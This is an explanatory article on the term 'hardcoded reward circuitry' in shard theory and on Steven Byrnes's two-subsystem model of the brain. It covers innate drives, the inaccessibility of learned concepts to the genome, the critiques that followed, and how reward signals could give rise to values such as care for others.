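# Hardcoded reward circuitry in shard theory and in Steven Byrnes's account of the brain

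## What the term means and the picture of the brain behind it

"Hardcoded reward circuitry" is a phrase from shard theory, an account of where human values come from that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two researchers in AI alignment, published in 2022. It means the brain circuits that the genome specifies and that issue a reward or a penalty whenever something meets their fixed triggers, such as sugar on the tongue. (AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers meant them to pursue. Pope and Turner turned to human beings because people are the only known general intelligences that grow up with human values.)

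The phrase comes from the summary of *The shard theory of human values*, the main essay in *Shard Theory*, a sequence of posts by Pope, Turner and colleagues, published in September 2022. They argue that human values are learned rules of thumb that influence a person's decisions in some situations and are inactive in others, not an enormously complicated set of drives written into the genes. On their view, these rules grew out of a much simpler system of "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry".

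Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, had described almost the same circuitry a few months earlier, under different names and in much more anatomical detail. Shard theory took much of its neuroscience from him, so the term "hardcoded reward circuitry" is hard to understand without his account.

### Reward, credit assignment and the world model

Both accounts take their basic ideas from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. A program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The rule that sets the reward is called the reward function, and it can be very short. The neuroscientists Chen and Macosko (2026) give an example from chess in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. The program AlphaZero gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and it learns all its superhuman strategy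 from that reward.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, gives an everyday human example. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and seeing the smile triggers the joke-teller's reward circuitry. The reward doesn't indicate which earlier thought or action led to it. That day the person had decided to visit the friend, picked the joke, and perhaps scratched an ear while telling it. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of these thoughts and actions the reward strengthens, making them more likely in similar circumstances.

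*Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), a post by a member of the group working on the theory, suggests that a brain might do this by strengthening whatever computations ran during the last thirty seconds, except those that were already running just before then. This rule is simple enough for evolutionarily old brain structures to run, but it is sloppy. It would strengthen the ear-scratching along with the joke, although over many visits only the joke would keep earning smiles. It would also miss the decision to visit if the person made it that morning, whereas CHAI's version counts that decision among the thoughts that gain strength. The overview acknowledges that it has no good account of how people get better at assigning credit as they grow older.

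The joke also depended on the person knowing what this friend finds funny, that she was at home, and that a smile means she is pleased. These learned concepts and predictions make up the world model. Very little of it could come from reward, which is too infrequent to teach so much.

### Shard theory's three assumptions

Pope and Turner build on three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, starts out *locally* random. Genes may well determine which regions connect to which, but they do not fix the fine wiring between neighbouring neurons, and experience has to make that wiring useful.
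- The brain learns by prediction. It guesses what will come next, compares the guess with what does come, and adjusts. The overview's example is guessing what lies at the edge of the visual field before looking there. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the world supplies the right answer and no teacher has to.
- The brain learns by reinforcement, and the rewards come from a system that the genes fix in advance, in circuits beneath the cortex.

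A person learns a world model through prediction and acquires wants through reinforcement. Whatever distinguishes human wants from those of another creature with a similar cortex must then come from the fixed reward system, from differences in how the learning parts are set up, or from experience.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes starts by defining "learning from scratch" in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022), the second post of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a "brain-like" AGI would use learning algorithms similar to the brain's.) A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights and an empty flash drive both fit the definition.

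Byrnes explains why learning from scratch differs from the blank slate doctrine, though the two sound similar. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the rules for turning stored content into output, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age, but it doesn't supply the learned content. Learning from scratch also doesn't have to mean learning from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise good birdsong but doesn't contain instructions for producing it. The learning parts of its brain work out how to sing it by trial and error, and we would rightly call the resulting song innate.

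Byrnes uses that definition to divide the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch and takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It includes the cortex (in a broad sense that covers the hippocampus) and the striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain, as well as the cerebellum, which makes up about another 10%, and the amygdala. The Steering Subsystem is the remaining part, under 10%, and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which do not learn from scratch and are already working at birth. The hypothalamus, which is important in his account, takes up about four cubic centimetres.

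The boundary is a hypothesis, and Byrnes has revised it. In July 2024 he took the pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, out of the learning part because he had decided that some of it works as an extension of the brainstem. He expects other small exceptions. He also expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to disagree flatly, because they hold that the cortex contains evolved modules for particular tasks. Chen and Macosko, however, have adopted both the division and its names.

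In *Two subsystems* (2022), the third post of the series, Byrnes compares the contents of the small part to "business logic", programmers' term for code that meets particular demands of the outside world rather than general needs such as memory management. His invented example is tax software that attaches two extra forms if the state is California or Texas, and another if the ledger reaches $500,000. No general principle yields these rules, so a programmer has to write each one. Byrnes thinks the genome likewise has to specify individual rules for an animal, such as raising goosebumps when it is cold, or contracting certain muscles and releasing certain hormones to make it vomit.

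Even a basic function on the list can be complicated. Chen and Macosko point out that swallowing requires dozens of head muscles to contract in a precise order, with adjustments for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach. They think this complexity is reflected in the brain's cell types. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but mostly of the same few types.

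Under one of Byrnes's rules, when an animal is short of food, its Steering Subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, slows growth and reproduction, and dulls pain. Only the second of these responses is a reward. Byrnes calls a component of the reward function, such as "eating when hungry is good", an innate drive or primary reward. Pope and Turner's phrase refers to this part of the Steering Subsystem.

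Innate drives differ from goals. A person can want to get out of debt, but Byrnes doesn't think anything in the hypothalamus represents debt. The goal develops through a long interaction between innate drives and learned concepts. Similarly, when he writes of drives "related to altruism", he means whatever circuitry ultimately leads most people to sometimes find altruistic acts motivating, and he doesn't expect it to match the dictionary definition of altruism. He thinks squirrels and humans have roughly similar learning algorithms, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn to seek status mainly because their brainstems reward different things.

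"Hardcoded" circuitry can also change over time. Sex drive rises at puberty through development, without learning. Byrnes also cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. That circuit changes with experience, but it works like a tally in a computer program because the genome fixes in advance what it counts and what the count affects. A learning algorithm, in his sense, may adjust millions of values, and what they come to represent isn't fixed in advance.

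### Why this is not the triune brain

A small, old-looking core under a large learning cortex will remind many readers of the "triune brain", which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 70s. In that theory, the brain has three layers that evolved one after another: a "lizard brain" (the brainstem and basal ganglia) at the bottom, a limbic system (the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus) around it, and the neocortex, the home of human intelligence, on top. Byrnes calls the theory rubbish but admits that his own resembles it.

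Byrnes objects that MacLean's layers group parts that belong together neither in function nor in embryonic origin, and that MacLean's history is wrong, since the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes instead sorts parts by whether they learn from scratch. He therefore groups the hypothalamus with the brainstem rather than the limbic system, and the striatum, a major part of the basal ganglia, with the cortex rather than the lizard brain. Neither of his two subsystems is newer than the other. Even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. Smells reach both it and the lateral horn, a separate region that Byrnes takes to be the fly's counterpart of innate processing. The proportions did change, however. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's and 87% of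 a human's.

Byrnes also wants to drop the triune picture's moral ranking, which puts base urges below and noble aims above. He finds traces of it in Jeff Hawkins, who wrote *A Thousand Brains* and whose writings helped lead Byrnes to a two-part view. As Byrnes reads him, Hawkins puts hunger and sex in the "old brain" and the wish to understand the universe in the cortex. Byrnes holds that every motivation, including compassion and the love of justice, comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem.

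He defends this in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his notes on the latest revision of the series. One argument is that if the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returned zero, the program would emit random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice. That seems right, but it shows only that motivation needs some source of reward, not that people have particular circuits for kindness. He has more direct evidence for such circuits from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of hypothalamus cells that coordinate parenting and sociality, as they have for aggression. Byrnes expects the same of humans, which is a reasonable extrapolation.

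### Who drew on whom, and how the terms line up

Byrnes's account came first. According to *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series halfway point* (2022), he had posted an instalment every week since January of that year and planned fifteen in total. Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) followed in July and argues that genes cannot wire reward directly to learned concepts. Turner opens it with a link to Byrnes's post on social instincts, credits conversations with Pope for the insight, and thanks Byrnes for feedback. The overview followed in August, and Pope and Turner's main essay in early September. The shard theorists have since acknowledged an enormous debt to Byrnes's picture of the brain and to private exchanges with him in spring 2022.

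The two sets of terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Shard theory | Byrnes |
|---|---|
| Hardcoded reward circuitry | Innate drives, or primary rewards: one part of the Steering Subsystem |
| Locally random cortex | Learning Subsystem, which also includes the striatum, amygdala and cerebellum |
| Values, made up of shards (learned influences on decisions) | Desires |
| Reflexes, mentioned in passing | Reflexes and other "business logic", a full part of the Steering Subsystem |

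The two accounts differ most in how much the fixed part of the brain does. In shard theory, it matters to values because it issues reward. The overview mentions that the brainstem also hardcodes some reflexes, but only to account for what newborns can do. Byrnes gives the Steering Subsystem several other functions. It can trigger behavior without the cortex, as when a mouse's brainstem detects what looks like an incoming bird and makes the mouse run. It can also direct attention. Newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that turns them towards human faces and speech, which affects what the cortex learns about.

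The Steering Subsystem also sends training signals other than reward. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone calls these "supervision signals" and describes them as much more varied than the rewards used to train current AI. Different signals may train different parts of the Learning Subsystem, and some parts may learn to predict a single bodily reaction, such as goosebumps or crying. Byrnes's account therefore gives evolution more ways to influence what a person learns to care about than an account that mentions only reward.

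Byrnes would not call the reward circuitry "crude", because he thinks it is intricate in its own way. He guesses that describing it would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. He and Turner at least agree on the relative sizes, since Turner had already explained in a footnote that by "simple" he meant simple relative to a hardwired detector for something like high social status, much as the code for a machine-learning experiment is simple relative to the network it trains.

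## What genes can and cannot connect to reward

Turner doubts that people are born with a status detector because he doubts that genes could attach one to the right place in the brain. Most learned concepts raise the same difficulty. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner's July 2022 essay, explains why he thinks the genome builds no circuit that detects thoughts about death and then sets off fear.

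### The argument from inaccessible concepts

Turner begins with an engineering problem. Suppose programmers want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn a concept of "tree" much like their own, so they plan to write a rule that looks inside its world model and counts the trees there. But they have to write the rule before training starts, when nobody can tell which parts of the network will come to represent trees, or in what form. Turner calls the tree concept inaccessible information, and he thinks human concepts are inaccessible to the genome for the same reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

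1. People learn concepts such as "death". These belong to the world model, which probably sits in a cortex whose fine wiring starts out random.
2. The position and encoding of a learned concept vary from person to person. Even the broad area that processes language varies.
3. A fixed circuit can respond to a concept only if its wiring leads to a place where that concept will reliably appear, in a form the circuit can use.
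4. So the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.

Turner leaves the third step mostly unstated, and it is the one his critics attack. The second step looks secure. Byrnes, who makes much the same argument, accepts that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to the millimetre, but he doesn't believe they store it in the same individual neurons. Small children have no concept of death, and some cultures might have two separate ones.

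Turner's conclusion is narrower than his essay's title suggests. He accepts that genes help shape the whole adult brain, including its concept of death, much as programmers shape a trained network by choosing the training procedure. He also accepts that natural selection favoured people who avoid dying. He denies only that selection did this by wiring a detector to the concept of death. He rules out similar detectors for thoughts about one's family, for cheating on a partner, for sunk costs, for telling fiction from reality, and for wireheading (stimulating one's own reward circuitry directly). He admits that this leaves a puzzle, because almost everyone cares about other people, yet on his view the genome cannot build a circuit that rewards thoughts about people.

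### What a fixed circuit can detect

Genes can connect sensory signals to reward because those signals enter the brain at predictable places. Turner has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces that takes its input from the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, and releases reward in response.

Byrnes's mouse, which runs from what looks like an incoming bird, shows how much such a circuit can do. The trigger is a dark blob expanding overhead. Yilmaz and Meister found in 2013 that an expanding dark disc alarms mice wherever it appears in the upper part of their view, but that they do not react to an expanding white disc, a contracting white disc, or a dark disc that dims without growing. Experiments published in 2018 suggest that the signal for this defence comes from the superior colliculus, an ancient part of the midbrain, and not from the visual cortex. So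 a circuit with no concept of "bird" can detect something that, in a mouse's life, is usually a bird. Because it detects only appearance, it also reacts to a disc on a laboratory screen.

The same approach may explain some human fears. One commenter under *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* said that recent work in evolutionary psychology suggests the visual system pays extra attention to shapes like those of snakes and spiders, which makes a fear response more likely to become paired with them. Researchers used to think the fear itself was hardwired. Another reader proposed a circuit that stores the face an infant sees most and links it to reward. The circuit would usually pick out a parent, including an adoptive one, without locating the learned concept of "family".

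### Turner's trilemma

Turner lays out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

- The problem of inaccessible information can be solved in AI, and the genome has solved it.
- The genome solves it in some way that AI designers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events and concepts.

He believes the last of these. He thinks it would be enormous news for AI alignment if the problem were solvable, or if human values arose without a solution to it.

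One objection to Turner's conclusion is that concepts might form in predictable positions relative to one another. The visual cortex first learns edges, then shapes, and the concept of a person might always form at a certain distance from those, where a fixed circuit could locate it. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas, so their concept of a person presumably forms somewhere else. The circuit would miss it, and blind people would lack whatever concern for others depended on the circuit. Turner concludes that such a circuit either doesn't exist or does little to explain why people care about one another.

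This is a good argument against a circuit that relies on position, but, as Turner acknowledges, it doesn't rule out one that finds the concept by other means. One reader imagined a genome that encodes the equivalent of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, connects itself to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. Turner grants that this kind of scheme is possible in theory, but he expects most of them to fail in practice.

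Turner's confidence has changed considerably. In the essay, he first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 8%. He lowered it to 3% in late August 2022, partly because of a 1950s dispute about pecking in newly hatched chicks. Konrad Lorenz had considered the pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements inside the egg.

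In October 2024, Turner raised the figure to 30%. His reason was gradient routing, a machine-learning technique that confines what a network learns from chosen data to chosen parts of the network. If programmers can determine in advance roughly where a concept will form, perhaps genes can too. Turner said it was unclear whether the genome does anything like this in the cortex, but the tenfold rise is a large concession that matters to anyone who cites the essay for the claim in its title.

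Jacob Cannell, who has long argued that the brain is a general learning machine, thinks the genome solves the problem through what he calls proxy matching. The genome encodes a simple circuit whose activity roughly coincides with the target concept. During a critical period, the learned concept becomes linked to that circuit and gradually takes over from it. His main example is imprinting. A chick's older brain circuits detect something like a large moving object that stays nearby, which is nearly always a parent. The chick's learning circuits then form a much more exact concept of the parent. If the first large moving object is a human or a glider, the chick follows that instead.

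Turner answered that imprinting starts from sensory signals, which are accessible to the genome. He and Cannell are partly arguing over a word, since both accept that a crude sensory trigger can lead an animal to care about something it has a learned concept of. Their substantive disagreement is over how far the method extends. Cannell applies it to jealousy, empathy and the urge to punish. Turner says he gets stuck whenever he tries to think of a proxy that would reliably pick out "someone is cheating me".

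### Signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, raised a related objection in a later review of the essay, which he called influential but confused. He points out that evolution had produced elaborate control systems to keep animals fed and out of danger long before the cortex existed. The cortex receives signals from these systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, and learns to predict them as it predicts everything else. Its concepts therefore form with ties to the older circuits, and the genome has little left to connect. Kulveit invites readers to test this by thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, which is enough to set off the body's old fear reactions.

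Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older control systems. But he asked whether anyone knows that these systems give the genome access to abstract concepts, and said he knew of no evidence that would justify confidence about it.

Kulveit's example shows that a thought can set off an old circuit, but not that the genome selected the thought. People have to learn what a gun is before the idea of one can frighten them, and experience ties the idea to the fear. In an earlier comment on the essay, Kulveit said it was unclear whether to call this kind of link direct or indirect.

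This mechanism greatly extends what fixed circuits can respond to. Any concept that reliably predicts hunger, fear or sexual arousal can become attached to the circuits for those states. In Byrnes's account, learned components that predict bodily reactions play a similar role. Concepts with no bodily reaction of their own, such as a sunk cost, would remain hard for genes to connect to reward. Love of family is less clear. Kulveit thinks bodily signals make it fairly easy to specify. Turner doesn't see how they help, but he doubts that it was very inaccessible to begin with, since at least some of one's family is usually within sight.

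### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, raised different objections to the argument in October 2022. His first was that genes don't need to depend on information about the adult brain, just as they don't need to depend on information about a finished spine. They spread if they happen to build a better brain or spine. This misses Turner's point, which is about development. Selection can favour people who fear death, but the genes it favours still have to produce that fear by some physical route, and Turner is asking which routes are possible.

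Miller's main evidence comes from behaviour genetics, which measures heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that goes with genetic differences. He cites a 2015 analysis that pooled 2,748 papers on twins, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs. The average heritability was 49%, and growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. He puts the heritability of political values and the five main personality traits at about 40%. In other animals, an analysis of 476 estimates found an average of 24% for behaviour. Miller concludes that shard theory, with its few simple innate rewards, comes close to a blank-slate view and that the data contradict it.

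Pope was surprised by the charge. He had roughly guessed that genes account for half the variation in a typical trait, values included. He said shard theory restricts how genes can influence values but makes no strong prediction about how much they do. Turner gives the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable, but our ancestors faced little selection for it, so the genome probably contains no circuit for mathematics. Genes could instead affect settings such as the learning speed or initial wiring of brain regions that people later use for mathematics. He expects the same kind of explanation for biases. He also sees no reason why the reward circuitry itself shouldn't differ between the sexes or change with age.

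Miller thought that shard theory also implies that heritability falls as children grow up and gain experience, whereas the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Byrnes finds such a rise unsurprising because, if people differ in their innate reward functions, they need time to find the ways of living and thinking that suit them. For example, a sheltered child with a disposition towards authoritarian ideas can't embrace them before hearing of them.

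Heritability is a poor test of Turner's claim because it measures how much genetic differences account for differences between people. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people who have lost one lost it through accident or illness, so the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, although genes build feet. If everyone had the same detector for thoughts about death, it would not show up in a twin study either. Playing basketball, which genes don't specify directly, is probably heritable, largely because height is.

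In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Carruthers uses other kinds of evidence to judge whether a piece of human knowledge has an innate basis: whether natural selection would be expected to produce it, whether it appears in people everywhere, and whether infants show it before they have had much chance to learn it. He also thinks most of the present debate about innateness concerns learning mechanisms, particularly whether people have special ones for language or for understanding other minds. Turner's argument is compatible with such mechanisms, because one that makes it easy to learn about minds doesn't need advance information about which neurons will hold the result.

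Miller's stronger argument is that animals track a wide range of things, including predators, mates, offspring and kin. If development seriously limited what evolution could make animals care about, he says, we would expect to see signs of it. Turner doubts that we would notice. He imagines an adult frog that understands that a certain undercurrent is dangerous, although nothing it can see or feel distinguishes the undercurrent. Selection might be unable to make frogs fear it, and biologists, impressed by everything frogs do avoid, would never list this as a failure. Turner's point is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test by watching animals. "Learning settings" could fit almost any heritability figure without explaining why a particular value runs in families. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward function would incline someone towards authoritarianism.

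### How complicated the circuitry is

Turner takes inaccessibility as strong evidence that the genome hardcodes only relatively simple machinery, which fits the word "crude" in shard theory's summary. In a comment on Miller's critique, Byrnes estimated the innate part at thousands of lines of pseudocode. He contrasted it with the preferences of someone who likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things. Nobody supposes that there are 5,000 genes for these preferences. Genes probably affect taste and the sense of beauty, and experience, such as a first kiss by the river, accounts for the rest.

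Byrnes adds that people have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is four billion synapses per gene, so the genome can't specify them one by one. But a short program can produce a very long output if the output follows a pattern, so the comparison doesn't prove that people learn everything else.

Inaccessibility doesn't imply that the reward circuitry is crude, either. Turner's argument limits what can trigger a reward, but not the number of triggers or how they combine. A genome could contain thousands of rules that depend only on sights, smells and the state of the body, and together they would be intricate even if each rule was simple.

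Chen and Macosko offer the best evidence so far that the fixed part of the brain is intricate. Their February 2026 review draws on atlases of the whole mouse brain that several groups published in 2023. Researchers made these atlases by measuring which genes are active in each of millions of cells, grouping cells with similar gene activity into types, and mapping where each type is found in the brain. The atlases show thousands of types across the whole brain but relatively few in the cortex, where neuroscientists had expected great variety. One estimate had allowed for as many as 1,000 types in the cortex.

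Chen and Macosko then relate the number of cell types in a region, T, to its number of neurons, N, by a power law, T = cNᵃ, where c is a constant. The exponent a is below 1 in the learning regions, so doubling the neurons less than doubles the types, and above 1 in the steering regions, where doubling the neurons more than doubles the types. Their text gives no values for the exponents. Their explanation is that a learning region can grow by repeating the same unit, as an artificial network grows by adding parameters, whereas each new innate behaviour needs its own inputs, outputs and timing, and so its own cells.

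The fit isn't perfect, because the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, is among the areas with the most cell types, but Chen and Macosko's lists put it in neither subsystem. Their agreement with Byrnes also isn't independent support for his theory, since they thank him for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for help during the writing. The cell counts are independent of him, because other laboratories produced most of the atlases for other purposes.

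Those counts are better evidence about the Steering Subsystem as a whole than about reward. Many of the cell types must serve breathing, swallowing, sleep and other functions that may never send a reward signal to the cortex, and nobody has worked out what share of them is involved in reward. A cell type is also not equivalent to a line of code, so the atlases can neither confirm nor refute Byrnes's estimate. But they do make it hard to believe that the fixed part of the brain is just a handful of simple circuits.

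Experiments that stimulate particular cells give more direct evidence. Chen and Macosko report that researchers have used this method in rodents to produce thirst, itch, nausea, the feeling of being short of air, and something like the experience of social isolation. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. So stimulating these regions can evoke social emotions as well as bodily needs. But an electrode bypasses whatever normally activates the cells, and the normal trigger for shame seems to be a thought about what other people think, which is the sort of thing Turner says genes can't detect. Much of the sorting of these cells is also unfinished. Byrnes's *Excerpts from my neuroscience to do list*, which he updated in July 2026, still lists literature reviews on the steering cell groups involved in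 social behaviour as work to be done.

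## How reward signals become values, including care for others

Pope and Turner use the example of a baby who enjoys juice to explain how a reward trigger as narrow as sugar on the tongue could produce a value.

### The baby and the juice

The process has four steps:

1. The baby gets hold of a juice pouch, more or less by accident, and drinks. The sugar detector fires and the circuits beneath the cortex issue a reward.
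2. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the drink, such as "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it". Pope and Turner call a rule of this kind a heuristic.
3. Meanwhile the baby's world model improves through prediction, until it can represent a pouch that is out of sight. Turning round or crawling to the next room now sometimes ends in juice, so credit assignment strengthens these actions too. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, a later critique, describes the baby progressing from grabbing the pouch to searching for it and working out where it might be.
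4. The heuristics that juice has strengthened come to work together as a juice shard. When the child considers several plans, the shard favours those that the world model expects to end in juice.

The shard steers the child towards juice because the child's world model represented juice when the reward arrived. The reward strengthened the shard, but the child doesn't plan to get reward and may not know it exists.

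A small calculation, which does not come from Pope and Turner, illustrates the difference. Suppose that a heuristic fires with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its strength. θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. Whenever the heuristic fires and a reward of 1 follows, the learning rule adds 1 − p to θ. After one reward, θ is 0.5 and p is about 0.62. After a second, θ is about 0.88 and p is about 0.71. The rule changes only heuristics that fired, so if the heuristic "do whatever triggers reward" has never fired, its strength stays the same no matter how much juice the baby drinks.

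This argument depends on the reward-seeking heuristic never firing. If it had even a small chance of firing, it eventually would, and reward would then strengthen it too. Shard theory's explanation for why it never fires is that a baby has no concept of reward, and by the time a person learns that brains contain reward circuits, she already has many other values, which influence what she is willing to try.

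### Why most people decline to wirehead

This is also how shard theory explains why most people would refuse an electrode in their reward circuitry. People judge the offer by the values they have now. Someone who cares about her children and her work would use her world model to predict that the electrode would be bad for both. Byrnes reasons similarly about addictive drugs. Before the first dose, the drug has not yet changed how a person evaluates things, and nobody becomes addicted merely by understanding how a drug works.

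Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who raised the heritability objection, could not see how shard theory would prevent people from hacking their reward systems. Many people do drink, gamble or take heroin, but addiction fits the theory fairly well. Once someone has taken a drug, reward strengthens whatever led them to take it, so we should expect reluctance before the first dose and craving afterwards.

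Hedonism is harder for shard theory to explain. People know the feeling of pleasure long before they know any neuroscience, and it is often present when reward arrives, so credit assignment ought to teach at least some of them to pursue pleasure for its own sake. Shard theory can treat this as one value among many, and it can explain why wireheading isn't universal. But it gives no estimate of how strong that value should be, so it can't explain how common wireheading should be.

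In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx explains the refusal differently. He treats reward signals as evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which the mind tries to estimate accurately, just as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away an object is. On this view, manufactured reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. The comparison may also apply to addiction, since many illusions persist after people learn that they are illusions.

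### What the juice example leaves out

Many things that please or hurt people produce no distinctive sensory signal like the taste of sugar. Pope and Turner admit that they cannot explain how the brain penalises embarrassment over a text message, since the letters look like any others and the sender may be miles away. They also leave open how things like money become rewarding through learning, and how much people acquire by imitating others. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* adds that the theory resembles conditioning but neglects top-down influences on what people learn to value.

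In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit a key shortly before giving pigeons grain, but withheld the grain whenever a bird pecked the key. The birds kept pecking it anyway. If reward strengthened only the actions that led to it, as in the juice example, they should have stopped.

### How a thought can set off an innate reaction

Byrnes has worked on the social part of this gap since 2019. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he calls the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He pictures a learned world model as a vast store of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". If Jun tells someone that Xiu finds them cute, a fixed circuit has to react to whichever pattern encodes this news, and it may have to react quite differently to the news that Fang does. This is Turner's inaccessibility problem, but Byrnes thinks evolution solved it.

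Byrnes begins his solution with the example of spiders. He believes the brainstem contains a detector that makes a person jittery when it senses something skittering, and that it is about as crude as the mouse's detector for birds. But people also get nervous when someone tells them a spider is behind them, which the detector cannot explain.

In Byrnes's account, the idea of a spider comes to trigger jitteriness through a short-term predictor, a small learning device located mostly in the amygdala and nearby parts of the striatum. It receives activity from the world model and predicts only that innate reaction. A signal from the Steering Subsystem then supplies the correct answer, and any error in the prediction adjusts the predictor. After a few encounters with spiders, the concept "spider" is enough to produce a strong prediction, which can set off the reaction with no spider in view.

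*Social drives 1*, which Byrnes published in November 2025, explains why a predictor has to extend the reaction from visible spiders to hidden ones before the reward signal is issued. If a brain punished only the sight of a spider, its owner could close her eyes and feel better. She might still avoid hidden spiders at first because they resemble visible ones, but no punishment would follow, and she would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. If the predictor triggers the real reaction when she thinks about a hidden spider, the thought stays unpleasant and she keeps avoiding the spider.

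The same mechanism would explain how things become rewarding through learning. It may also explain why the pigeons peck when the light comes on, since pigeons eat by pecking, if a predictor that has learned to predict grain from the light can trigger that movement.

A predictor could easily learn the wrong association. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the predictor might connect Swift with fear. Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, and by letting the predictor learn only while the person is attending to what they see.

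A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* doubted that this mechanism is selective enough. People who see a spider land on an old exercise bike in a dark basement also pay attention to the bike, but they don't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that the predictor does learn something about the bike. He thinks one incident makes the bike only weak evidence of danger, too weak to notice, and later uneventful encounters with bikes erase the association. This is reasonable, but it makes the mechanism harder to observe.

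### Reading what another person feels

Byrnes assumes that the brainstem has crude detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. Together they switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A short-term predictor also lets the flag come on when someone is only thinking about another person.

The Steering Subsystem then needs to know how that person feels. Byrnes's proposal is that the flag briefly withdraws attention from one's own bodily feelings, which leaves the concepts for those feelings free to respond to something else. In a comment, he worked through the case of a smile:

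1. A child learns to recognise her own pleasure, and learns that smiles go with it.
2. While she is attending to her own feelings, a predictor learns that the concept of pleasure goes with the brainstem's innate pleasure signal.
3. She sees a friend smile. The flag draws her attention away from her own feelings, so the smile can activate the concept of pleasure by association, and the concept activates the predictor.
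4. The predictor does not learn at such moments. Otherwise it would discover that the child herself was feeling no pleasure, and would gradually stop responding to smiles.

The Steering Subsystem thus receives a pleasure signal while the flag is on, a combination that indicates someone else seems pleased. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation but warns that even this name may overstate it. It lasts a fraction of a second and doesn't require the child to take her friend's point of view. It also works only for feelings. A person can imagine that a friend is looking at a saxophone, but the brainstem can't use that information because it has no representation of a saxophone.

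One commenter doubted that thinking "she's happy" has enough in common with being happy for this to work, and suggested that people are born with reactions to facial expressions. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that share the concept of juggling. He also pointed out that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which they could hardly get from faces. This is a good reason to doubt that social intuitions come mainly from inborn reactions to faces, but only experiments could show whether the shared concept is active enough to drive a circuit in the hypothalamus.

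### Sympathy and approval from one circuit

Byrnes then proposes what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. In much simplified form, its reward is r = a × f × v. The term a is the burst of bodily arousal on noticing the other person, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. The term f is positive if one regards that person as a friend and negative if as an enemy, and v is how they seem to feel, positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. A friend's pain is therefore punishing and an enemy's pain is rewarding. A boss and a neighbour may both count as friends, but the boss's moods have a stronger effect because more depends on them.

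The circuit contains nothing that detects what other people think of oneself. Byrnes argues that it doesn't need to, because of when it fires. Few things set it off as strongly as eye contact, and a person who has just made eye contact is usually thinking about whoever they are looking at. Much of the pleasure that the circuit picks up is therefore pleasure about oneself, and people come to want that in particular. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four types:

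| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire one |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with them |

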